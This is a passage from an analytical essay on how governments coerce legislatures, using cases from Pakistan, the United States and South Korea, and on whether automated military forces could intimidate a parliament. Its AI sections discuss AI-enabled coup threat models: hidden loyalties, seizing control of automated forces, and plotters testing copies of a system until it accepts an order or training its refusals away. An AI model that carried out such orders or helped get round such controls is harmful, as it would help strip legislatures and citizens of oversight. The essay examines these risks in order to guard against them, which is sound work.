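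The government denied coercing anyone, and the army's standing position is that it stays out of politics. Negotiation also explains some of the yes votes. Fazlur Rehman, who led the religious party Jamiat Ulema-e-Islam, had complained of pressure on his members too, but after weeks of talks he got the government to drop its plan for a separate constitutional court. His party's five senators then voted for the bill, which he had helped rewrite.

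Few members had much time to read the amendment. Verfassungsblog's *Fractured Foundations and Pakistan’s Kafkaesque Constitutional Amendment* (2024) notes that the cabinet approved the draft on Sunday afternoon, the Senate passed it that evening, and the National Assembly finished at about five the next morning. The Assembly's 225 votes included several from members elected with PTI's backing. Nukta's *Behind closed doors* (2024) describes tight security, restrictions on the press and efforts to keep important legislators out of sight until they were needed. A government might hide wavering supporters to shield them from their own party or to stop them from changing their minds. Either way, reporters could not ask them whether they had come willingly. The loss of any two of them would have defeated the amendment.

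### The 27th Amendment and the army chief

The 27th Amendment rewrote Article 243 of Pakistan's constitution, which governs command of the armed forces. It created a Chief of Defence Forces, a post that automatically goes to the sitting army chief, according to the European Union Agency for Asylum's *Major judicial and constitutional reforms*. The army chief was Asim Munir, whom the government had promoted to field marshal after a clash with India in May 2025. Al Arabiya's *Pakistan grants lifetime immunity to president, current army chief* (2025) reports that the change also gave him command of the navy and air force.

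Five-star officers now keep their rank, uniform and privileges for life and have lifetime immunity from arrest and prosecution. JURIST's *Pakistan dispatch* (2025) describes the immunity as covering civil proceedings too. Parliament can remove such an officer only by the procedure for impeaching the president, which requires two thirds of both houses sitting together, or 288 of 432 members. Any 145 legislators can therefore keep a field marshal in place. Pressuring a minority of members would be enough to protect him, whereas passing the amendment required a supermajority.

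The opposition boycotted the Senate vote on 10 November, according to Free Press Journal's *Pakistan Parliament Passes Amendment Granting Lifetime Immunity To Army Chief Asim Munir* (2025), so nobody voted against the bill. It received exactly the 64 votes it needed, and would have failed without any one of them. Two of those votes came from senators who broke with their parties, Saifullah Abro of PTI and Ahmed Khan of Jamiat Ulema-e-Islam. The National Assembly then passed the bill with changes by 234 votes to four, according to APP's *NA passes 27th Constitutional Amendment with two-third majority* (2025), and the Senate had to approve it again on 13 November.

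The government was in a much stronger position in the lower house than a year earlier, mainly because of a court ruling. In July 2024 the Supreme Court had found PTI entitled to a share of the seats reserved for women and religious minorities, but the Election Commission did not carry out the judgment. The 26th Amendment then moved such cases to new constitutional benches, and in June 2025 one of them overturned the judgment. Most of the disputed seats, including about twenty in the National Assembly, went to the coalition. The later amendment passed the lower house with 234 votes, and without those twenty or so members it would probably have fallen short of the 224 it needed.

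Azam Nazeer Tarar, the law minister, defended the 27th Amendment mainly as a judicial reform. Nukta's *27th Constitutional Amendment presented in Pakistan's National Assembly with additional changes* reports his argument that other democracies also have separate constitutional courts, and that opposition members had been invited onto the committee reviewing the bill. Both points are fair, but neither is a reason to give a serving officer immunity for life.

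In the autumn of 2025, a Supreme Court bench was hearing challenges to the 26th Amendment. Before it ruled, the 27th Amendment moved constitutional cases to the new Federal Constitutional Court, whose first judges the government chose. Two Supreme Court judges, Mansoor Ali Shah and Athar Minallah, resigned in protest. The constitution also bars courts from questioning an amendment on any ground, although the Supreme Court claimed a limited power to do so in 2015. JURIST warns that judges may now give more weight to the professional consequences of their rulings. Anyone who wants to prove that Roonjho or Ehsan voted under duress would have to do so before the new court.

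### The American video on unlawful orders

In the United States, the administration tried to punish six Democratic members of Congress for what they said to soldiers in a video released in November 2025. It was not trying to extract a vote. No bill depended on the six members, and nobody kept them out of a sitting.

All six had served in the military or the intelligence services. In the video, they told service members that they could, and must, refuse illegal orders. ABC News (2026) notes that they did not say which orders they meant, although the Pentagon was then attacking alleged drug boats in the Caribbean and many legal experts doubted that the strikes were lawful. President Donald Trump called the video seditious behaviour punishable by death and shared a post that called for hanging its makers. The legislators said that the FBI was investigating them.

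In February 2026 federal prosecutors in Washington asked a grand jury to indict all six. A federal grand jury has 16 to 23 members, and at least 12 must agree to a charge. The Week's *Judge blocks Hegseth from punishing Kelly over video*, citing NBC News, says that the prosecutors persuaded none of the jurors.

The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had another way to punish one of the six, Mark Kelly, an Arizona senator on the Armed Services Committee. Kelly is a retired Navy captain and the only one of the group who served long enough to draw a military pension. On 5 January 2026 Hegseth issued a formal letter of censure and began proceedings to lower Kelly's retired rank, which would also cut his pay. Kelly sued a week later.

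The government argues that retired officers who draw a pension remain subject to military law. It says this law can restrict speech that the First Amendment would protect in a civilian, because armed forces depend on obedience. It also argues that Kelly had encouraged disobedience to lawful orders.

The last step is difficult because the video referred only to illegal orders. Just Security's *Lessons from the Pentagon's Empty Case Against Mark Kelly* treats this as the most obvious flaw in the Pentagon's claim. The government answered by reading the video together with Kelly's later criticism of particular operations. If a senator tells troops to refuse illegal orders and also calls a current operation illegal, the troops may well conclude that they should refuse to take part in it. That inference is not absurd, but judging whether military operations are legal is a large part of an oversight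 committee's work. Under the government's reasoning, a member with a military pension who did so publicly would risk losing rank and pay.

On 12 February, Judge Richard Leon blocked the Pentagon from punishing Senator Mark Kelly. He found that courts had never applied the military's narrower speech rights to retired service members, let alone to one who oversees the armed forces in Congress. *Judge blocks Pentagon from punishing Sen. Mark Kelly* (Kunzelman and Cappelletti, 2026) reports that he dismissed the claim that Kelly wanted an exemption from military justice as "Horsefeathers!" The preliminary injunction protects Kelly while the lawsuit continues but does not decide the case.

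Hegseth had promised an immediate appeal, writing that "sedition is sedition", and the Justice Department filed notice on 24 February, according to OPB's *Pentagon appeals order blocking Sen. Mark Kelly's punishment* (2026). The other five members in the video filed their own brief with the appeals court (Goodlander, Crow and colleagues, *Brief for Amici Curiae*, 2026). Three judges heard the case on 7 May. Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight* quotes the government's lawyer saying that retired officers who want none of the obligations of membership "must give up the benefits". The judges disagreed about whether Kelly had ever urged anyone to disobey a lawful order, and Law360's *Mark Kelly v. Pete Hegseth, et al* (2026) predicted a split decision. Its list of developments in the appeal ends with that hearing and shows no ruling.

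Thomas Massie, a Republican, has since proposed eight articles of impeachment against Hegseth, mainly over military action in Iran, Venezuela and Yemen that Congress had not authorised. The allegations also included retaliation against Kelly (Murray, 2026, *Hegseth ouster stalls, but Kelly feud goes on*). On 10 November 2026 the House voted 211 to 204 to send the articles to its Judiciary Committee. *House Republicans sidestep effort to impeach Hegseth* (Kime, 2026) describes the vote as quashing the effort. Democrats could revive it when they take control of the House in January (Popli, 2026, *House Republicans Block Hegseth Impeachment, but Democrats Could Revive Effort in January*).

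Kelly has kept speaking out, so there is no sign that the threat worked on him, but its effect on others would be harder to see. A retired officer thinking of running for Congress, or a member deciding whether to question a strike in public, now knows that a defence secretary may target a pension and that stopping him can take a lawsuit. In Seoul, the Assembly had time to vote partly because some officers did not carry out orders to remove its members. A legislature that may one day depend on such officers has good reason to let its members tell them what the law allows, as the video did.

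### What the Inter-Parliamentary Union counts

The Inter-Parliamentary Union, which investigated the removals in the Maldives in 2017, keeps the main international record of abuses against legislators. Its Committee on the Human Rights of Parliamentarians takes complaints from legislators, their families, colleagues and human rights groups, and asks the authorities to respond. In 2021 it handled the cases of 673 parliamentarians in 44 countries, up from 552 in 42 countries the year before. The most common abuses include wrongful suspension or loss of a seat, unfair trials, threats, arbitrary detention and violations of free expression.

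The yearly total counts people with cases before the committee. Cases can stay open for many years, so the total includes old abuses as well as new ones, and one purge can add dozens of names at once. The total may also rise because more members have heard of the committee and trust it enough to complain.

None of this shows how many votes the pressure changed. Working that out would require the date of each abuse, the next vote it could have affected, the number of votes required and how the member would otherwise have voted. A member jailed for a speech may have a strong case even if no vote was near. The detention of 21 members of India's lower house in 1975 did not change the result, but in Pakistan two senators may have been enough to change it.

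The count is also likely to miss threats that succeed. Legislators who refuse and go to prison have strong reason to complain, as do their colleagues and families. A legislator who gives in keeps the seat and gets back any relative being held, and complaining would mean admitting to having voted under duress. Roonjho admitted this but retracted it the same day.

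## Whether automated forces could intimidate the legislature that controls them

A legislature can restrain an armed force by holding a veto over its use, but the veto works only while members can meet and vote without fear of that force. Soldiers have given legislators reason for fear at least since Pride's Purge. An automated force is a military or police system that can act on a command without a human carrying out each act. No government is reported to have used one against its own legislature, so we have to judge whether it would threaten legislators more than soldiers do mostly by reasoning from what soldiers have done, with a little evidence from tests of AI systems.

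### Automated forces in late 2026

The United States is gathering its scattered military drone programmes under one headquarters. On 30 September 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, describes it as the military's twelfth combatant command. A combatant command directs forces from several services, and its commander answers to the president through the defence secretary. Each service will set up a component of the new command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

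The Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander for the Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working by 1 October. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, notes that a new combatant command needs a statute. But under the memo, dated 30 November, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass one. The Pentagon could therefore set up part of the command without a vote in Congress, using powers the secretary already has. The command's approved mission covers combat and does not mention a domestic role.

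Congress has also done little to limit how such a force could be used. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a post by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that only a Pentagon directive governs American autonomous weapons, and that the government could rescind it at any time.

Most military robots will scout, clear mines and carry supplies, according to Vision of Humanity, a website run by the Institute for Economics & Peace. It reports that two Chinese manufacturers each sold more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, while American manufacturers together sold fewer than 500. With so few robots, an American force sent to search a parliament building and carry its members out would still have consisted mainly of people. Machines are better suited to watching a building, following individuals or attacking from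 the air.

### The argument from automation

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the best-known version of the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published in April 2025. Seizing a country has always required many people to cooperate, including soldiers to use force and officials to keep the state running. Any of them might refuse, and that prospect deters many attempts. If AI systems do this work, a leader only needs to control the systems. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes three ways to gain that control: building systems that are openly loyal to one leader, giving systems hidden loyalties, and keeping the most capable systems for a small group.

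*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) extends the list of people who might take over an automated military beyond politicians already in office to foreign enemies and people at the companies that build it. A cyberattack would be especially attractive to an enemy, who could use it to take control of the weapons as well as disable them. Legislators facing automated forces outside their chamber might not know who was giving the orders.

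These works are mainly about seizing power outright, and the argument changes when the aim is to force a vote. Rulers who had soldiers still wanted votes because officials and judges look for legal authority. If AI systems replaced the officials too, a ruler would have less use for a recorded majority and might ignore the legislature. Legislators are probably most exposed to intimidation during a transition, when machines can surround the chamber but people still run the courts and tax offices.

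An effective veto could also expose a legislature to coercion. If the machines could not operate without a valid vote, anyone who wanted to use them would need that vote and would have a reason to threaten the members who could refuse it.

All of this is reasoning about what people with such machines would do. There is better evidence for its premise that human reluctance has sometimes protected a legislature.

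### What reluctant soldiers did

Most of the soldiers in the earlier cases obeyed their orders, from Pride's men in 1648 to the military police in Busan in 1952. Human armies have coerced legislatures for centuries, which limits how much automation could add.

But the list of successful purges makes soldiers look more obedient than they are. A ruler who expects troops to refuse usually does not give the order, so such cases are less likely to leave a record. Nobody knows how many attempts the prospect of refusal has prevented.

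Events in Seoul in December 2024 show how reluctant officers can hinder an order after it has been given. An airspace officer delayed the helicopters, police commanders let members through the gates for a time, and two field officers did not carry out the order to remove them. Forethought thinks that commanders' refusals probably prevented a greater catastrophe, but citizens were also resisting, so it is hard to say how much the officers contributed.

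Others in the same chain of command complied. Newsday reports that the Constitutional Court removed Cho Ji-ho, the national police chief, for carrying out Yoon's orders when he clearly knew they were unlawful.

The airspace officer and the police commanders caused delay because they wanted a reason for their actions. Software controlling the airspace would have approved or rejected the helicopters in seconds, depending on who had set its rules. The soldiers broke into the building only 28 minutes before the vote, so a faster force might well have stopped the vote, though this is an inference from a well-documented timetable.

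Automation could also weaken the protection that legislators get from acting together. In the hypothetical chamber used earlier, 45 of the 100 members oppose a bill. Each values having refused at 5 and expects a punishment of 15. Suppose the government can find only enough willing men to punish ten members, picked at random from those who vote no. If all 45 refuse, each has a 10 in 45 chance of being punished, and the expected punishment falls to 3.3. Voting no is then worthwhile even for members who are sure to lose the vote, and it remains so for any member who expects at least 30 others to vote no.

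If machines could punish all 45 members, each member's expected punishment for refusing would stay at 15 however many refused. Members would then vote no only if they had a real chance of deciding the result. These figures are invented. A government can also frighten many people with a few punishments if they do not act together, as Colombia's mayors found in 2002, so machines would make the most difference against members who have organised.

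Soldiers can also go to prison for what they do, as some of the South Korean officers did, and anyone given a similar order in future has reason to consider that risk. A machine has no career or liberty to lose, so if one person can direct hundreds of machines, fewer people have to consider the risk of prosecution.

Courts would also have fewer human witnesses. Much of the case against Yoon came from generals and their subordinates. But a machine's records might be more complete than a soldier's memory. Forethought argues that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than humans because they create records automatically. Governments do not currently have to provide comprehensive logging, however, and Forethought wants legislatures to require it. Even good records would mainly help a court afterwards and would not get a blocked member in to vote.

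### Finding the members who matter

On the night of Yoon's declaration, even finding the 14 people on the arrest list took some effort, and the head of military counterintelligence had to ask the National Intelligence Service where they were. The Constitutional Court, in the verdict translated in *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, also described similar attempts to locate retired judges, including a former chief justice. It found that these attempts pressured serving judges by suggesting that the executive could have them arrested at any time.

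The court therefore treated tracking as a form of intimidation, even though nobody arrested the judges. It did not assess whether any serving judge had changed a decision. The finding is still useful because automation would make tracking much cheaper. Forethought expects AI to allow surveillance and data processing on a scale that could help prosecute unprecedented numbers of political enemies. A government with access to phone, camera and travel records might follow all 300 members of an assembly continuously and choose the few whose votes it needed.

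A force that depends less on soldiers could, however, remove the danger of soldiers coercing the legislature for their own ends. In 1648 the New Model Army set out its political demands in a Remonstrance and then purged Parliament to get them. Machines without aims of their own would not do this. The danger would then come from the people who command them, or from anyone who had taken over that command.

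### Machines that refuse

Designers could try to make the machines refuse unlawful orders. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight language models 322 prompts designed to elicit violations of the laws of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90 per cent of the prompts, and the best refused over 98 per cent.

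The experiment shows that AI systems can recognise many openly unlawful requests. The *Framework* nevertheless calls the refusals fragile, with no guarantee that they would persist in long exchanges, under deliberate attack, or in highly autonomous systems. The models were also answering text prompts, not controlling weapons. Newer systems have since replaced the best performers, which included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

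Orders against a legislature often look more ordinary than the prompts in that experiment. The police who closed the gates in Seoul could cite a decree that banned the Assembly's activity. A machine might be ordered to keep everybody away from a public building during an emergency. To refuse, it would have to work out that the decree was unlawful, or at least recognise that some of the people outside were members on their way to a vote.

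*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a more mechanical safeguard, a legal interlock that blocks any attack outside the approved mission plan. A log records who authorised each attack and under what legal instrument. The commander and a legal officer still decide whether an attack would be lawful. If a navigation error led a drone to target a parliament, the interlock could block the attack, but it would allow the attack if the commander had put the parliament in the plan.

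A machine that can refuse an order to surround parliament might also wrongly refuse an order in war, and an enemy could try to trigger such refusals. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether military AI that controls dangerous weapons can be allowed any human-style disobedience. It also suggests that countries might want their adversaries to keep humans in control, because humans are capable of compassion. But each country has an incentive to automate its own forces for speed and efficiency.

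Existing military AI also has weaknesses that could affect whether it refuses orders. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists poor performance in new conditions and vulnerability to deliberate deception. A siege of the national parliament would be unfamiliar to almost any system, and the people giving the orders would have a strong incentive to mislead the system about it.

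Copies of a single system would also tend to refuse or obey together. Suppose an operation depends on ten officers who decide independently, each with a 10 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 65 per cent. If the operation instead depends on ten copies of one system that always make the same decision, and each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, the chance of any refusal is only 10 per cent.

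However, one refusal may not be enough to stop the operation, and probably was not in Seoul. If it takes at least three, enough of the ten officers refuse about 7 per cent of the time, while the machines refuse 10 per cent of the time. Whether identical machines are a better or worse safeguard therefore depends on how many refusals are needed. Real officers also influence one another, which makes the difference between them and the machines smaller.

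Plotters can also test machines in advance. A plotter who sounds out a colonel risks being reported, but could give a copy of the AI system one version of an order after another until it accepted one. If the plotters also controlled the system's training, they might remove the refusals altogether. The security of a built-in refusal therefore depends on the controls over who can test and change the system.

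### Crews and suppliers

Automated forces still need people to launch, repair and supply them. According to Vincent, the Pentagon also told the armed services in its memo to expect directions on career fields for robotics. The new command will therefore have human specialists, who could refuse to take part in an attack on Congress, but only if they knew what the machines were doing and could stop them.

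*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, argues that human supervision of autonomous weapons breaks down in realistic conditions. Operators tend to trust the machine and have too little time to check it, so they rubber-stamp its decisions. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) makes a related argument about AI agents that analyse intelligence and help manage battles. Commanders find these agents useful because they take the initiative and interpret information themselves, but this also leaves the people involved in that work with too little influence over the result.

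Both works are about combat, where seconds can matter. A blockade of a parliament may last for hours, which would give a crew more time to see what was happening and object. But the crew might be far away, with no crowd in front of them and no colleague asking why they were there. The Seoul airspace officer stopped the helicopters because the procedure required his approval, and a protest from someone whose approval wasn't required might not have delayed them.

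Companies can refuse too. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, reports that Anthropic refused to license its AI models to the Pentagon for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The company objected to the weapons at least until its models could ensure that they would not misfire on civilians or friendly soldiers. Its relationship with the Pentagon then broke down.

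This is evidence that a supplier may turn down a government, and mass surveillance is the use that would help most in tracking legislators. But when a supplier refuses, it usually does so while negotiating a contract, long before any crisis, and the government can then look for a more willing company. Forethought notes that contracts often require suppliers to retain no data. A supplier under such a contract might learn from the news about an operation against the legislature.

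### Stop votes and approval votes

How much any of these forces could achieve also depends on which side needs the votes. South Korea's 2024 vote was a stop vote, needed to end a use of force already under way. In an approval vote, the legislature must agree before a use of force can begin or continue, and the authority for it lapses without that agreement.

The demand to end martial law passed with 190 votes when it needed 151. If soldiers had kept out any 40 of those 190 members, the motion would have failed with 150 votes, even though nobody in the room opposed it.

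Suppose instead that martial law had lapsed unless the Assembly approved it, and that members had voted on party lines, with 108 in favour and 192 against. If approval needed more than half of the members present, the president could still have won by excluding 85 opponents, which would have made the vote 108 to 107. If approval needed more than half of all members, he would have needed 151 votes however many opponents he locked out, so he would have had to make 43 of them vote yes.

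The table compares the two kinds of vote, assuming that every member not excluded attends and follows the party line. The first figure is 42 rather than 40 because it is calculated as if all 192 opposition members had come to the Assembly.

| Kind of vote | Base of the majority | What the president must do to keep martial law |
|---|---|---|
| Stop vote | All members | Exclude 42 opponents |
| Stop vote | Members present | Exclude 84 opponents |
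| Approval vote | Members present | Exclude 85 opponents |
| Approval vote | All members | Make 43 opponents vote yes |

Basing the threshold for a stop vote on members present would help less than it appears to in the table, because the vote would still need a quorum. South Korea's constitution requires more than half of all members to attend an ordinary vote. If the president's 108 supporters stayed away, excluding 42 opponents would leave 150 members, one short of a quorum.

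The quorum would help the opposition in an approval vote decided by members present. If the government excluded 85 opponents, the other 107 could walk out and leave only the president's 108 supporters, too few for a quorum. The president would have to keep at least 43 of those opponents in the room. Police forced members to attend for a similar reason in Busan in 1952.

Assuming a strict party-line vote also favors Yoon, since 18 members of his own party voted to end martial law. If they had also voted against approving it, he would have started with 90 votes. He would have needed to exclude 121 opponents if approval required a majority of members present, or win over 61 if it required a majority of all members.

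Armed force is better at keeping people out of a building than at getting them to vote yes. In South Korea's vote to stop martial law, a member who was too frightened to attend had the same effect as one who voted to continue it. If martial law had instead needed the approval of a fixed share of all members to continue, that member's absence would have helped end it. Under that rule, a drone blockade of the Assembly would prevent the vote needed to keep martial law in place.

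An approval vote can still be coerced, although it gives an attacker less reason to block the doors and more reason to threaten individual members. About seventy South Korean members changed sides in 1952, and soldiers could again bring opponents to the chamber and threaten them there. A government could also pressure 43 selected opponents or their families at home, as Pakistani opposition leaders said security men had done in 2024. Systems that tracked members would be more useful for this kind of pressure than armed machines around the building.

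The government could also try to reduce the number of members. If it annulled 85 opposition seats and persuaded whoever counted the votes that the Assembly now had 215 members, its own 108 votes would be a majority. Austria's government made a similar argument in 1934.

An automated force has more opportunity to intimidate legislators when they vote to renew its authority than when they first approve it. Before the first approval, the force has no authority to deploy, so legislators can vote before it surrounds them, although other soldiers or police could still threaten them. By the time of a renewal vote, the force is in position and has had time to collect information on where legislators live and whom they meet. Its commanders may also lose their authority if the vote fails.

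Delay also has opposite effects under the two rules. Yoon's troops would have gained from each hour they kept the Assembly from voting. If martial law had needed approval by a deadline, the same delay would have brought it closer to expiring. A fast automated force would therefore be most dangerous to a legislature that has to assemble before it can stop anything.

Approval votes have a serious drawback in a real emergency. If a foreign attack kept 150 of the 300 members from attending, the other 150 could not approve the country's defence even if they all wanted to. An enemy with its own drones might even attack the legislature to make approval impossible. This risk is a good reason to let a president act first and seek approval afterwards, at least for a short time.

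Both kinds of vote also depend on somebody obeying the result. Rhee ignored the Assembly's vote to end martial law in 1952, and a leader could ignore the expiry of an approval just as easily if the machines kept operating without it.

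## Ways to protect a vote on the use of force

Most of the safeguards legislatures have today date from a time when the threat came from soldiers, police or a hostile majority. They would still matter against an automated force, because people would still decide where to send it, whom to detain and how to count the votes.

### Counting every member

Under Germany's post-war constitution, the Basic Law, a government gains nothing by keeping opponents away from a vote on a constitutional amendment. Article 79(2) requires yes votes from two thirds of the members of the Bundestag, the lower house, and two thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments. Article 121 defines the Bundestag's membership as the number of members fixed by law. The Bundestag elected in 2025 has 630 seats, so an amendment needs 420 votes there even if opponents are absent or in prison.

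Requiring the votes of two thirds of all members would not have stopped the Enabling Act, which received 444 votes, 12 more than the 432 needed in a parliament of 647. But it would have let the Centre Party defeat the bill alone, because only 13 supporters would have had to switch to no, rather than 86 under the rule in force. This would have given the party's deputies more reason to vote no, but it would also have given the government more reason to threaten them.

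Other articles limit what even a sufficient majority can do. An amendment must expressly change the text of the Basic Law, and a statute that lets ministers issue regulations must state the content, purpose and scope of that power. The 1933 act met neither condition, and it let the cabinet depart from the constitution without changing its wording. These limits depend on a court willing and able to enforce them.

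The membership figure also needs protection. In the English text published by Legislationline, Article 41 lets the Bundestag decide whether a member has lost a seat, but the member can appeal to the Federal Constitutional Court. Only that court can ban a party. A German cabinet could not lawfully annul seats by decree the way Austria's cabinet did in 1934. It would need the court's help, just as the Maldivian government had help from its own country's court in 2017.

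Votes on the use of force have weaker protection. The Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that the government needs the Bundestag's consent to send armed forces into action abroad, and a majority of the votes cast is enough. The quorum is more than half the members, or 316. If only 316 attend and all vote, 159 members, about a quarter of the house, can approve a deployment. Excluding opponents could still help a government win such a vote, and requiring 316 yes votes would remove the incentive to exclude them.

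### The rules the Bundestag kept

The Bundestag's quorum is set only in its rules of procedure, which an ordinary majority can change. The Reichstag's rules could be changed the same way, and in March 1933 the Nazis used this to count absent members as present. *Lehren aus Weimar* (Sieberer 2016) uses committee minutes to trace how the Bundestag wrote its first rules, and finds that the Bundestag drew almost no lesson from that episode.

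On 20 September 1949 the new Bundestag provisionally adopted the Reichstag's rules as of December 1922. Those rules predated the attendance rule, so the Bundestag did not have to repeal it. The permanent rules of December 1951 kept most of the Weimar text and mainly added question time and public committee hearings.

Sieberer found no mention of the attendance rule in any recorded debate. No one discussed requiring a larger majority to change the rules, or preventing the majority from changing some of them. This is surprising, because Paul Löbe, who had criticised the attendance rule in committee in 1933, helped to draft the new rules. The Bundestag did require a two-thirds majority to depart from its rules in a particular case. But the Reichstag had required unanimity for that, and a smaller majority in the Bundestag could amend the rule instead.

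The minutes record no reasons, so Sieberer's explanations are tentative. Twenty-nine members had sat in the Reichstag, and many politicians blamed Weimar's collapse on the president's emergency powers and on splinter parties, not on parliamentary procedure. In the short term, the larger parties also wanted to deprive the Communists of the rights of a parliamentary group, and they set the minimum size of a group at 15 when the Communists had 14 members.

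A safer way to deal with members who obstruct business by refusing to vote is to count them towards the quorum if they are present. Since 1890 the US House of Representatives has let its clerk note the names of members who are in the hall but do not vote, and include them in the count. A majority can then overcome the obstruction, but still cannot count members who are at home or in a cell.

### Control of the building

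Article 40 of the Basic Law gives the president of the Bundestag police powers in its building. Nobody may search the premises or seize anything there without the president's permission. A minister therefore cannot lawfully send police into the chamber on the pretext of keeping order. The Weimar constitution contained a very similar clause, but in 1933 the Reichstag president entitled to keep the SS out of the building was Göring, a leading member of the Nazi Party, which had sent them in.

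South Korea passed a comparable law after Yoon declared martial law in December 2024. Asia Business Daily's *Kwon Hyangyeop* (2025) reports that Kwon, a Democratic Party member, introduced the bill 16 days later and that the Assembly passed it on 3 July 2025. International IDEA's *Government revises martial law rules to limit executive overreach* (2025) reports that the amended Martial Law Act bars soldiers and police from entering the Assembly without the speaker's approval. The act also prohibits other attempts to obstruct members.

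Stopping the Assembly from meeting was already unconstitutional, so the new law mainly helps officers who are unsure what they may do, as some police commanders were in 2024. A commander in that position can now ask whether the speaker has approved. Software could check for the speaker's approval much more easily than it could judge whether a decree is lawful.

A rule that soldiers and police need the speaker's approval to enter the legislature could fail if the speaker supports the president, or if soldiers seize the speaker first. South Korean President Yoon's arrest list included the speaker, Woo Won-shik. If nobody is free to give approval, police also cannot lawfully enter to protect members, who may need them, as they did when a mob surrounded the Assembly in 1952. Letting deputies from different parties act for the speaker in a fixed order would reduce both risks. The legislature also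 needs guards who answer to it. In 2026 a court convicted the police officer who had headed the Assembly's guard on the night of the blockade.

### Immunity from arrest

Under Article 46 of the Basic Law, nobody outside the Bundestag can ever prosecute or discipline a member for a vote or speech there, except for defamatory insults. As under the Weimar constitution, the police also need the house's permission to arrest a member, unless they make the arrest during the offence or by the end of the next day. The Bundestag can also suspend a member's detention.

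Under Article 39 of Germany's Basic Law, a Bundestag's term lasts until its successor convenes, so sitting members keep their protection through an election. In 1933, many deputies had no protection between the dissolution of one Reichstag and the opening of the next. People elected to the Bundestag for the first time still lack protection for up to 30 days after the election, until the new house meets.

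Immunity can shield a member who has committed a serious crime, so constitutions let the legislature lift it. But a government with a majority can use this power against its opponents, as Venezuela's did in 2013. One remedy would be to let a minority of members demand a detained member's release for the duration of a vote. German law offers a precedent for this kind of minority right, since it lets a quarter of the Bundestag demand a committee of inquiry.

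Legal protections such as immunity do not get members to a vote if the police ignore the law. South Korean members had immunity in 1952, but military police still towed away a bus with 45 of them inside. Immunity may give a hesitant officer a reason to refuse such an order, and it gives a court grounds to punish those who obey.

A legislature could instead postpone any vote while the police hold a member without its consent. That might work for an approval vote, because the government would delay its own authority to use force by detaining a member. But it would be disastrous for a stop vote, because the government could arrest a single member to keep the legislature from ending martial law.

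### Moving the legislature

A legislature that can meet elsewhere is harder to surround. In June 1783, unpaid soldiers surrounded the building in Philadelphia where the American Congress met. Pennsylvania's government would not call out its militia, and Congress moved to Princeton. The modern House of Representatives allows its Speaker to convene it elsewhere within the seat of government, according to a House hearing record from the 108th Congress. That would help if troops held only the Capitol, but not if they controlled all of Washington.

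The power to move a legislature can also put it under its attackers' control, as happened at Saint-Cloud in 1799, when the decree ordering the move was irrevocable. Letting a majority revoke a move and choosing alternative sites before a crisis would make that harder to repeat.

### When too few members are left

In January 2005 the US House adopted a rule for a catastrophe that leaves it without a quorum, which is normally 218 of its 435 members. The House's rules set out the steps:

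1. Quorum calls lasting more than 72 hours in total fail to produce a quorum.
2. The Sergeant-at-Arms, the House's chief security officer, reports that a natural disaster, attack, contagion or similar calamity is responsible.
3. The Speaker consults the majority and minority leaders on the report and announces it to the House.
4. Further calls lasting more than 24 hours also fail.

The members who answer the final call then become the "provisional number" of the House, and a majority of them is a quorum. If 100 answer, the quorum is 51, and 26 votes can pass a bill. The provisional number has no minimum, so it could in theory fall to two members or even one, as Roll Call's *GOP Blocks Efforts to Halt Change to Quorum Rule* (2005) pointed out.

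After a real disaster, the rule would let the survivors vote to stop a use of force when the full House could not, but an armed group could also benefit from it. The rule covers attacks, and the report it requires must list members who are unhurt but unable to attend, which could include people in custody or behind a blockade. By holding opponents for a little over four days, the group might lower the number of votes its supporters needed. The minority leader has no veto, and members cannot appeal the Speaker's announcement.

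The rule contains two protections against a purge. The provisional number rises again as missing members return, and the remaining members cannot use the lower quorum to remove a colleague who is unharmed but unable to attend. The remnant of the French Council of Five Hundred removed colleagues in this way when it expelled 61 deputies.

Brian Baird, a Democratic representative, objected that the rule was unconstitutional because the Constitution allows fewer than half the members only to adjourn and to compel others to attend. David Dreier, the Republican who chaired the Rules Committee, replied that the framers meant the government to be able to preserve itself. Baird's textual argument seems stronger, and even some supporters of emergency powers wanted a constitutional amendment instead.

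The House, rather than a court, settled the objection by voting to go ahead, since the Speaker does not rule on constitutional questions (Congressional Research Service, *Voting and Quorum Procedures in the House of Representatives*). The rules passed by 220 votes to 195. By June 2020, nobody had used the provisional quorum or challenged it in court (Marquette, *What's in a House quorum*, 2020). In *H. Res. 5* (2025), the House carried its existing rules forward with some amendments.

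Germany has an emergency body, the Joint Committee, chosen in advance. It has 48 members, 32 from the Bundestag in proportion to party strength and one from each of the 16 states. The Bundestag's members on the committee may not belong to the federal government. If the country is under armed attack and the Bundestag cannot meet in time, the committee can declare a state of defence with two thirds of the votes cast and at least 25 members in favour. An attacker cannot change the committee's membership by controlling who reaches the chamber, and the committee cannot amend the Basic Law. But its 48 members are easier to find and threaten than the 630 members of the Bundestag, and a small commission suited Repnin in Warsaw for the same reason.

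### Voting from a distance

Remote voting could defeat a blockade because members would not have to reach the building. The US House set a partial precedent during the pandemic when, from May 2020, it let absent members name a colleague as a proxy. According to the House rules manual, each proxy could act for up to ten absent members, who counted towards the quorum. Committees could meet and vote online.

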